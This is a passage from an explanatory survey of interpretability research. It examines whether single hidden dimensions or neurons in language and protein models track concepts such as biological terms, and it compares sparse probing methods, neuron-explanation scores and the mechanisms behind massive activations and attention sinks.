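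Single neurons can matter in these circuits. Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" More recently, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Tigges and colleagues, 2026) reported sparse neuron computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with short descriptions that predict when the neurons fire strongly.

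### Dimensions and neurons against learned features

Cunningham and colleagues made an early comparison that included raw residual dimensions. They trained sparse autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 hidden dimensions. GPT-4 described each unit from text that activated it, and a language model used the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. A unit's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. The first five learned features in one layer scored between −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (mainly the number 5).

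Learned features scored higher on average than raw dimensions, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis, in a comparison that used 150 of each per layer. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. One learned feature fired mostly on apostrophes, while the raw dimension that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different activation levels.

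This was reasonable evidence that a *typical* hidden dimension is hard to interpret, but it is weaker evidence against a claim about one dimension in 2,304, because an average over 150 dimensions can be low even if a few of them are easy to interpret. The scoring also replaced the negative values of raw dimensions with zero, which would erase a mostly negative pattern like that of Gemma's dimension 1046.

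The gap has since narrowed for neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a few active features at a time. They kept only each layer's strongest neuron activations and counted a neuron's positive and negative values as two units. On a benchmark of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, neurons matched or outperformed transcoder features in all eight comparisons, which covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

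Two-word phrases were the exception, and they exposed a weakness in the test. Across 1,500 phrases, neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988. AUC is the probability that a random example of the concept gets a higher value than a random non-example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most, it contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can separate a phrase from most other text and still respond more strongly to something else. At an AUC of 0.988, an average of 1.2% of non-examples still outrank an example, which is a lot of text when the phrase is rare.

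Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Samples from a neuron's whole range of activations were harder to interpret, because the weaker activations fall into several unrelated groups. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is dedicated to the colour. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons do isolate "red".

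On the other hand, many transcoder features closely matched a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up more than half of all feature activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times matched a neuron, except at the largest size. Features that don't match a neuron may partly reflect the random starting point, although Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open how far the model represents them.

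None of this rehabilitates hidden dimensions, because the argument from the nonlinearity doesn't extend to them.

### Single units in protein and cell models

Some of the best comparisons for biological content come from models that were never trained on biology text. Protein models are trained on amino acid sequences, and cell models are trained on counts of gene activity. A unit that marks a zinc-binding region in a protein is therefore unrelated to the words "zinc" or "protein". Studies of these models can still show how well a single raw dimension, found by searching for the best match, tracks a biological category.

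Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, ran such a search in two sizes of the protein model ESM-2, with 320 and 1,280 hidden dimensions. They used 110 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, each marking the amino acids that belong to one kind of region. For each annotation, they shortlisted up to 512 units whose average activation differed most between amino acids inside and outside the region. They then trained a one-variable classifier on each unit, picked the best by cross-validation and tested it on held-out proteins.

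The amino acids outside the region came from the same proteins as those inside it, so a unit that only recognised a protein family would not separate the two groups. The equivalent test for dimension 2106 would be to compare biological and ordinary words within the same biology questions.

They compared raw dimensions, ESM-2's own neurons, autoencoder features and "meta-neurons", which are units in a separate network they trained to turn random noise into realistic ESM-2 activations. They also tested ten properties of whole proteins, such as electric charge, scoring each by rank correlation.

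| Best single unit | Regions, small model (AUC) | Regions, large model (AUC) | Whole-protein properties, small model | Whole-protein properties, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden dimension | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |
| ESM-2 neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |

Raw dimensions did much better than you would expect from the rotation argument. In the larger model, they tied with autoencoder features on the 110 annotations and scored slightly higher than neurons. They did so with only 1,280 dimensions to choose from, while even the smaller model's autoencoder had 10,240 features. On whole-protein properties, however, the best dimension scored well below the best autoencoder feature.

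Meta-neurons beat raw dimensions on 106 of the 110 annotations in the small model and 102 in the large one. Part of this advantage may come from having more candidates, since the search covered meta-neurons at three noise levels. Hinjos and Urcelay also checked whether the meta-neurons contained information that the autoencoder features lacked. Where a meta-neuron had beaten the best single autoencoder feature, up to 20 features together matched it for 94 of 104 annotations in the small model and 101 of 105 in the large one. Most of the meta-neurons' advantage over autoencoder features therefore came from holding in one place information that the autoencoder spread across several features.

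An AUC of 0.872 is good evidence that a dimension carries information about a region, but the dimension is still far from selective. Suppose 20 of 1,000 amino acids belong to the region, and the dimension's values inside and outside it follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 16 of the 20 would also catch about 218 others, for a precision of about 7%.

Learned features tend to have a clearer advantage in studies that test whether people or language models can *interpret* a unit. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025), learned features were more interpretable than ESM-2 neurons for every autoencoder and transcoder tested. A blinded study of two cell models found a similar result with a human judge. The models were scVI, which compresses the activity of 8,000 genes into 50 numbers, and scGPT, a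 transformer that reads 1,200 genes and represents a cell with 512 numbers. The study's "neurons" appear to be individual numbers in these representations, so they would be closer to hidden dimensions than to neurons in a feed-forward block.

For each model, an immunologist judged the interpretability of 20 random positions and 20 random learned features from the ten cells that most activated each unit and the genes that most influenced it. The immunologist found the learned features more interpretable in both models. An automatic comparison with known biological pathways gave the same result, although nearly half of the learned features had no interpretation from either method. The size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one judge and 20 units of each kind per model.

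The same researchers then trained classifiers on all 512 of scGPT's raw positions at once, and on 5,000 learned features. The classifiers identified seven types of immune cell with an accuracy of 0.87 from the raw positions and 0.86 from the learned features. For three phases of the cell cycle, where guessing would give 0.33, the accuracies were 0.48 and 0.49. The raw positions held about as much of this information as the learned features, but the immunologist found them harder to interpret one at a time.

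## How are candidate dimensions found and scored?

Roh and colleagues ranked dimensions by the size of their values on biology questions, without labeling which tokens were biological. In most other searches, researchers first label each token or passage as having or lacking the concept, then look for the units whose values best separate the two groups. They disagree about how to measure this separation, and some popular measures give high scores to the wrong unit or the wrong label.

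### Ranking by labels

The prompt "The cell makes ATP" has two biological tokens and two ordinary ones. Dimensions A to D below have the same invented values as in the earlier importance score example, and E is new.

| Toy dimension | "The" | "cell" | "makes" | "ATP" | Difference of class means | Mutual information (bits) | Tokens a single threshold gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
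| B | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| C | −20 | 20 | −20 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| D | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.31 | 3 of 4 |
| E | −20 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |

The *difference of class means* is the absolute difference between a dimension's average value on biological tokens and its average on the others. C scores high on this measure, although its importance score was zero. B scores zero because its value is constant. D is zero on both biological words and on "makes", but a single 80 on "The" raises its average on ordinary words to 40, so it ties with C. Gemma 2 has outliers like this on the marker that opens the text, so anyone who uses this measure on its hidden dimensions should leave that marker out.

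The measure also depends on scale. A dimension whose values are typically 100 times larger than the rest can have the largest difference between the groups even if the groups overlap almost completely. The F-statistic, a standard test, corrects for this by comparing the difference between the groups with the spread inside each one.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about the label. With two biological tokens out of four, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A, C and E each remove all of it. D removes 0.31 bits, since a value of 80 identifies an ordinary word but a value of zero could mean "cell", "makes" or "ATP". Mutual information can therefore find patterns like E, where the biological tokens lie in the middle of the range and the class means are equal. However, a high score doesn't show that the dimension's values are *higher*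 for biological tokens. Mutual information is also harder to estimate. Real activations rarely repeat exactly, so treating each value as its own category would make every dimension seem perfectly informative. Gurnee and colleagues use an approximation that compares each value with its nearest neighbours.

A third approach is to train a classifier and see which dimensions it relies on. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trains a linear classifier on all dimensions at once and ranks them by the size of their weights. Adding a penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. But if two dimensions carry nearly the same information, the penalty can remove one and keep the other, so a low-ranked dimension may still be informative.

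### Sparse probing

A *sparse probe* is a classifier that may use at most k units. With k = 1, it amounts to a threshold on one dimension, and it classifies a token as biological if the dimension's value is above (or below) that threshold. The last column of the table shows the results of this k = 1 probe. E does no better than D in that column because no single threshold separates E's middle values from both extremes.

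To find the best single dimension (k = 1), a researcher can try all 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma 2 layer. But there are about 2.7 million pairs and about 540 trillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues use two methods that avoid testing every set. *Adaptive thresholding* starts with many units, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats. *Optimal sparse probing* uses an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k units would fit the training data better, although it often reached its one-minute time limit before finishing on larger sets.

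They compared these methods on the neurons of seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest of the seven has 524,288 neurons. The labels covered more than 100 features in ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text. The scores below are average F1 scores on fresh data, using the best layer in each case. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier fires on most examples of the concept and most of its firings are on the concept.

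| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of a penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest method does as well as any for a single neuron and takes a fraction of a second. The comparison slightly favors it, because every method chose from a shortlist that Gurnee and colleagues had made using difference of class means. A neuron with a pattern like E's might never have reached the mutual information step. In the random row, eight neurons score 0.755, so a probe with larger k can score fairly well without any of its neurons being special.

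A large improvement from k = 1 to k = 5 may mean that the concept is in superposition, spread over several polysemantic units, or that it is a collection of narrower concepts with a unit each. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different types of athlete, and only one of these neurons fires on any given athlete. "Biology" could easily be this kind of collection, since Gemma-2-9b-it has two candidate dimensions for it. Checking whether the units fire on the same tokens helps distinguish the two explanations.

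Sparse probes sometimes fail to find a small set of neurons that encodes a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that mark false statements, probes using few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising as neurons were added, reaching 90% at about 1,024. They suspect that even this probe was detecting endings the model had given a low probability, rather than a representation of falsehood.

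### Neurons for French, Go and patents

The best single-neuron results were for what Gurnee and colleagues call context neurons, which respond to the kind of text a token is in. They averaged each neuron over a whole passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language, programming language or source. This turned up neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents. Because a neuron for French nouns alone could also have a high average, they then recorded the activation on every token, which confirmed that the neurons respond to nearly all tokens in their context. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model activates on the word "return" only when it is in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. (Masking these neurons mostly hurts predictions in the matching context.)

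The same check would help interpret dimension 2106, because "cell" can refer to part of an organism, a prison or a spreadsheet. If the dimension is high for all three senses, it responds to the word, whereas a high value only for the biological sense would mean that it must also draw on the surrounding text.

Even the context neurons have exceptions. Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, which programmers write in ordinary language, and the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons each have a single meaning but say this is extremely hard to prove, because a neuron could also respond to something so rare that random samples would miss it.

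A model's categories may also have different boundaries from ours. A search for verb neurons in the largest Pythia model found one that fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds. A similar case in biology would be a dimension that responds to molecules and tissues but not to species.

### Compound words and a false success

Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that recognise 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the full phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The search looked successful at first, as many individual neurons separated the passages ending in the full phrase from the others almost perfectly.

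They then tested these neurons on a much larger body of text, where the neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were in the middle of German words that begin with "Schönhe". The probe had classified every example in its test set correctly, but the test set contained none of these phrases.

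The phrase can still be detected by combining several such neurons. Three neurons in one layer each respond to "social security" and to many other things, but those other things differ between neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations, the total was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else.

The 21 compound words include the biomedical terms "gene expression", "cell lines", "clinical trials", "blood pressure" and "side effects", and the nine sources that the passage-level probes had to recognise include abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Neither set tests whether a neuron detects biological vocabulary. The contrast examples for "gene expression" include "gene" followed by any other word, so a neuron that fired on all of genetics would count as a failure. In the PubMed task, the alternatives were sources such as court opinions,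 Enron emails, patents, Wikipedia and computer code, so a neuron that responded to the style of scientific abstracts, regardless of subject, could do well.

A neuron can have a nearly perfect score and still be mislabeled. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to the titles of scientific papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95 on the probe's dataset. When they counted its activations in running text, paper titles explained fewer than half of them, and most of the others were section titles. On average, between 11% and 50% of the examples in their datasets have the feature, depending on the group, which is far more than the share of tokens that belong to a title in ordinary text. With so many positive examples, the rare other things that activate a neuron hardly affect its score.

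### Single hidden dimensions in Gemma

These case studies are all about neurons, which are more likely than hidden dimensions to have individual meanings. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a result for hidden dimensions in a model close to the one of interest. Its sparse probing test focuses on k = 1 and uses labels such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. Probing the raw dimensions of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B gave a score of 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5 if the two classes were the same size. Every autoencoder tested did significantly better.

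The size of the improvement depends on the autoencoder, and the test is noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, at the same layer, changing only the random seed. The best single latent had an average accuracy of 0.722. A difference between two single runs means little unless it is at least 0.035, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.722 is probably real, though the two figures come from different studies. The autoencoder also provides 28 times as many candidates for each label as the model's dimensions do.

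Chanin recommends a larger version of the test with 113 sets of labels, on which a difference as small as 0.004 is reliable at k = 1. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also uses these 113 sets, with the best one or five units.

Another experiment, in *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026), suggests why raw dimensions do poorly. For each of 36 tasks, the researchers averaged each dimension in layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B over the tokens of a passage, picked the dimensions whose means differed most between classes, fitted a classifier on 4,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. They then repeated the procedure after removing 768 directions from each vector, keeping only the 1,536 along which a change has the largest average effect on the model's final layer.

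Removing information in this way raised accuracy at both layers when the probe could use only a few coordinates. On the 113 tasks, it made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. After this step, the vector still has 2,304 coordinates, but each is a weighted mixture of the original dimensions. Some of these mixtures evidently separate the classes better than any single raw dimension, presumably because the raw dimension also carries unrelated information that the step removes.

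None of these tasks is about biological terms, and all the Gemma figures are averages over tasks. These figures make a clean biology dimension less likely in advance, but an average score of 0.65 is still quite compatible with one existing.

### A good ranking and a good classifier

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that a probe's success with the top-ranked dimensions often does not show that the ranking was good, because the success may be due to the probe itself.

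One study used the multilingual version of BERT, an older model that predicts missing words and has 768 hidden dimensions, which the researchers call neurons. The task was to identify grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages, and combining languages, properties and three layers gave 156 cases. The researchers ranked the dimensions in three ways: by the weights of a linear classifier, by a classifier that models each dimension as a bell curve, and by the difference between class means. They also reversed each ranking, putting the supposedly worst dimensions first, and added a random order, for seven orderings in total. They then tested both classifiers with all seven.

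If accuracy reflects the ranking, any classifier given the top-ranked dimensions should beat any classifier given random ones, which should in turn beat any given the bottom-ranked ones. Almost half of the cases followed this pattern. In many of the others, once the classifiers had enough dimensions, the bell-curve classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked ones. In some cases, the bell-curve classifier fitted the data badly and lost to a linear classifier using the wrong dimensions.

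Antverg and Belinkov traced much of the bell-curve classifier's advantage to memorisation. They gave every word a random label and measured how well each classifier learned the labels. The bell-curve classifier learned them better, so its accuracy on real properties depended more on memorising individual words. Parts of speech are especially easy to memorise because pronouns and articles form short, closed lists.

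If "mitochondria" and "enzyme" appear in both the training and test sentences, a biology probe with 100 dimensions can learn to recognise those two words without finding anything that biological words have in common. Holding out whole words, not just sentences, would prevent this. The risk is much smaller when the probe uses only one dimension (k = 1), because a single threshold can memorise almost nothing. This is one reason Gurnee and colleagues favour very sparse probes.

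In this study, the simplest ranking, by difference of class means, usually produced slightly less accurate classifiers than the other two, but the dimensions it picked were the most consistent across languages. In one layer, 70 of the top 100 dimensions for grammatical number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

### Scoring one candidate

Suppose a search has produced a candidate, and a researcher runs it on 10,000 tokens, 300 of which are biological. The dimension fires on 100 tokens, and 73 of these are biological. (The 73% matches the result for dimension 2106 on its 100 highest tokens. The other numbers are invented.)

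| | Biological | Not biological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Doesn't fire | 227 | 9,673 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

In the table, 73 of the dimension's 100 firings are on biological tokens, a share of 0.73. It fires on 73 of the 300 biological tokens, a share of 0.24. The dimension therefore looks good or poor depending on which share a paper reports.

Researchers use the names "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways for these two shares. Gurnee and colleagues call 0.73 the precision and 0.24 the recall, while Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the names the other way round. Both usages are correct, because Gurnee and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier that predicts the label, while Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire.

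Two common scores combine the shares and come out the same under either convention:

F1 = 2 × 73 / (100 + 300) = 0.365

IoU = 73 / (100 + 300 − 73) = 0.22

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of biological tokens on which the dimension fires, divided by the number of tokens that are biological, make the dimension fire, or both. F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank any set of candidates in the same order and there is no point in reporting both.

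The candidate's F1 of 0.365 is far better than chance, since a dimension that fired on 100 random tokens would hit about three biological ones and have an F1 of 0.015. Much of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is due to the cut-off of 100 tokens. With 300 biological tokens in the text, even a detector that made no false detections would catch at most a third of them, for an F1 of 0.5. If a lower threshold made the dimension fire on 400 tokens, 220 of them biological, the share of firings that are biological would drop to 0.55, but F1 would rise to 0.63. A fair test uses one set of tokens to choose the threshold and another to compute the score. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly choose their threshold using a small separate group of units.

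### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 scores from 19 studies of vision and language models and asked which can be trusted. Their example is a unit that fires on pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires only on the dogs and the cat. If the score is the share of firings that fit the label, "animal" scores as high as "pet", because all three of those pictures show animals. "Dog" also ties with "pet" if the score is instead the share of pictures fitting the label that make the unit fire, since it fires on both dogs. A useful score should be higher for "pet" than for either alternative.

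Their two tests are general versions of this example. The *missing-labels test* randomly deletes half of a correct set of labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* doubles the number of labels by adding random false ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. Both changes make the description worse, so the score should fall.

The tests can be run on the 10,000 tokens, counting the dimension as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't to keep the arithmetic simple. After the deletion, 150 tokens are still labelled biological, and the dimension fires on an average of 36.5 of them. After the addition, 600 tokens are labelled biological, and the dimension fires on about 73.8 of them.

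| Score | Original labels | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that are biological | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Share of biological tokens caught | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.945 |
| Difference of class means | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.120 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| IoU | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

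Accuracy is the share of all tokens on which the dimension and the label agree. It rises when half the correct labels are removed, and it is nearly useless for a rare concept because a dimension that never fired would score 0.970 on the original labels. The share of firings that are biological rises very slightly when half the labels are nonsense. F1, IoU and correlation fall in both tests.

To pass, a score had to fall by a small but noticeable amount for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones. The real units came from eight settings, among them hidden layers, output layers and trained probes. Five of the 18 scores passed:

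- correlation (the ordinary kind, between the activation and the label)
- cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that the two shares trace out as a threshold moves
- F1
- IoU

The other scores failed mostly because they don't work well for rare concepts. In the simulations, when a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, nearly every score could detect the extra labels. As the concept became rarer, the failing scores hardly changed when the labels got worse. Biological terms make up 3% of the tokens in the invented example and would presumably be rarer in most everyday text.

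Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random labels, because random labels may seem an artificial way to make a description worse. The results were essentially the same.

### What this means for dimension 2106

The 73% score for dimension 2106 is the share of its firings that fit the label. In the extra-labels test, this score did not fall for any real unit. It can't show that "biological terms" is a better description than a broader one such as "scientific terms", because every biological term in the list would also fit the broader one. Roh and colleagues' comparison with mathematics questions partly addresses this limitation, but they would also need the biological tokens that the dimension missed to calculate an F1 score.

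The difference of class means also fails the missing-labels check. When used to choose the best label for a fixed unit, it scores "metabolism" too highly if the unit responds to all of biology. It can still be a good way to search for units that match a fixed label, because it is quick and finds them about as well as the alternatives do.

The same applies to the AUC that Hinjos and Urcelay used for single dimensions in protein models, which Oikarinen and colleagues list as "inverse AUC". Randomly deleting half of a region's labels would leave this AUC almost unchanged, so Hinjos and Urcelay's figure of 0.872 for raw dimensions isn't evidence that the regions are the best description of what those dimensions track.

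Labels made by a language model need similar care. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write biology passages, labels those as positive, and treats a general collection of text as negative. Some of the general text will also be about biology, so the labels are incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues found that studies of this type tend to use scores that fail the missing-labels test, which means the scores don't detect this problem. They suggest having a second model label all of the text instead.

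Because a score can pass both tests and still be poor, Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known meanings, such as the output neuron for a particular class, to measure how reliably each score ranked the correct description above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Accuracy reached 0.72, the difference of class means 0.70, and the share of firings that fit the label 0.67. The share of labelled examples on which the unit fires reached 0.80, close to F1, even though it fails the missing-labels test.

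Correlation and cosine similarity are close in that comparison, but they can differ a lot for a hidden dimension, because it can have a large value on every token, whereas neurons are often near zero when inactive. Suppose the candidate is 40 when it fires and 0 otherwise. Its cosine similarity with the original labels is 0.42 and its correlation is 0.41. Adding 20 to its value on all 10,000 tokens leaves the correlation unchanged but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.25, although the dimension separates biological tokens from the others just as well as before. A dimension stuck at 20 on every token would have a cosine similarity of 0.17. Oikarinen and colleagues warn about this weakness, which matters here because the importance score of dimension 2106 implies that its average is not close to zero.

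In Gemma 2, a single token can distort correlation. If the candidate had a value of 2,000 on the marker that opens the text, as dimension 334 does, its correlation would fall from 0.41 to 0.08. Removing the marker solves the problem. A score based only on the order of the activations would also avoid it, but the rank-based version of correlation fails both tests. The version of AUPRC that orders tokens by activation is a better choice. It narrowly failed in one simulation, and only for concepts present in half of all inputs, which biological terms are not.

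## Do the largest dimensions carry content?

Roh and colleagues chose their dimensions by size, on the theory that a dimension becomes large because it specialises in a subject. Other researchers trace the most extreme values to how transformers combine normalisation and attention, which has little to do with what a text is about. In Gemma-2-2b-it, this second explanation fits dimension 334 fairly well but dimension 2106 poorly.

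In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the extreme values and defined a *massive activation* as one whose magnitude is above 100 and about 1,000 times the median magnitude for its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer, and at most four of them are massive activations. These are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Over 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it hardly depends on the text. Setting these values to zero ruined the model's predictions, but replacing them with their averages left the predictions almost unchanged.

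An *outlier dimension* has large values on many tokens rather than enormous values on a few. The same team used an earlier definition with a threshold of 6 and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

### How a massive activation forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. It starts in one or two early feed-forward blocks. In Llama 2 7B, it starts in the second of 32 layers. Each neuron in these blocks multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so doubling the input can quadruple the output. For a few hidden dimensions, the weights strongly amplify any input that points in one direction. That direction is nearly the same for all of these dimensions, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

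Whether a token points in that direction depends mostly on its position. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same transformation to it in every text, which turns it towards that direction. When the team put each vocabulary entry first, more than 98% of entries spiked in each of seven models, but the same entries rarely spiked later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can also spike, because some early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

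The residual stream then carries the spike forward. The middle blocks also add to these dimensions, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more late blocks then cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31.

In between, every block normalises the vector before using it. The example below shows the effect on two different first words in a toy model that has four dimensions and normalises a vector by rescaling it so that its squared values average 1.

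| | "The" | "Cells" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | (1, 1, 3, −2) | (1, 1, −4, 5) |
| Normalised | (0.52, 0.52, 1.55, −1.03) | (0.30, 0.30, −1.22, 1.52) |
| After a block adds (1000, 500, 0, 0) | (1001, 501, 3, −2) | (1001, 501, −4, 5) |
| Normalised | (1.79, 0.90, 0.01, 0.00) | (1.79, 0.90, −0.01, 0.01) |

The two words are easy to tell apart before the spike, but after it, later blocks receive almost the same vector for both. An attention head can learn to attend to this constant vector by default, for example when no other token is useful. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an *attention sink*.

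Sun, Chen and colleagues observed this concentration in LLaMA2-7B on an MMLU exam prompt that began with the same kind of line Roh and colleagues use. From layer 3 on, most attention went to the two tokens with massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to find out what causes the spikes. The largest value in the standard version was 3,818. It rose to 12,275 without weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, and the model predicted text slightly worse. Training on twice as much text improved the predictions but reduced the largest value to 1,848. The size of a spike is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps the model.

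An extra normalisation step at each block's output reduced the largest value to 520. The attention sinks remained, and predictions improved slightly. Gemma 2 also normalises its blocks' outputs, yet dimension 334 still averages about 2,044 on the opening marker. This may be because Gemma 2 multiplies each normalised output by a learned scale, which can make it large again. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that the extreme values in Gemma-2-2B grow from layer to layer instead of staying level, and suggests that normalising both before and after each block may be the cause.

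### What later papers confirm and dispute

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations appear abruptly in an early feed-forward block and persist in the residual stream. They add that the normalisation step just before this block contributes, because its learned scales amplify the first token far more than the others. In Qwen3-4B, this happens in layer 7. Their single-layer explanation may be too simple for some models, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues list blocks in two layers for Qwen2.5 7B.

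Shi and colleagues also found that once the spike has formed, the first token's vector is nearly the same for inputs from different tasks, even though the token itself changes with the input. Qwen3-4B doesn't put a special marker at the start of a text, so its first token is an ordinary word.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, agree with Sun, Canziani and colleagues on where the spike starts and how it persists, but dispute part of their explanation. Sun and colleagues assume that the smooth curve inside each neuron leaves its input almost unchanged for tokens that spike. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of six models. In their account, a single dimension of the block's input triggers the spike.

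In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the trigger is dimension 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the other four. In a test using random numbers as the block's input, the output spiked when the largest number was moved into dimension 894, but not when it was moved into dimension 0 or 1742. So one dimension can have a specific and important function in a model without representing any subject.

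The spikes' location varies more than these accounts suggest. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also found them on starting tokens and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* also found them on words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models.

### Frequent words or task knowledge?

The mechanism behind massive activations doesn't explain dimensions that are large on most tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for such dimensions in the last layer of eight models, using 50,000 passages. A dimension qualified if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer.

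In Pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 dimensions are outliers. The model normally predicted 7,504 different tokens across the 50,000 passages. With all dimensions except the outliers set to zero, it predicted only 195, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times. With only the outliers removed, it predicted 11,116 different tokens. The outlier dimensions boost common words whatever the context. Even where Pythia predicts "States", they boost "the" about as strongly as they do where it predicts "the", and the other dimensions have to outweigh them.

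Five of the eight models showed this pattern, but Gemma-2-9B did not. Its six outlier dimensions had almost no net effect on the words they seemed to favour, and Macocco and colleagues suggest that they may work more like the mechanism behind attention sinks. The frequent-word explanation is therefore doubtful for the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it. Dimension 1068 of that model peaks on "the" and "of", but this doesn't support the explanation, because those are words in the input and the finding concerns the words a model predicts next.

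In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff reached a conclusion closer to that of Roh and colleagues. They took the vector that a model produces for a whole input, fitted a threshold to one dimension at a time, and compared the result with a classifier that used every dimension. On QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT's performance was 22.26% lower using only the largest outlier dimension than with the full classifier, but 0.56% lower using only the fifth largest. In a few cases, a single dimension did better than the full classifier.

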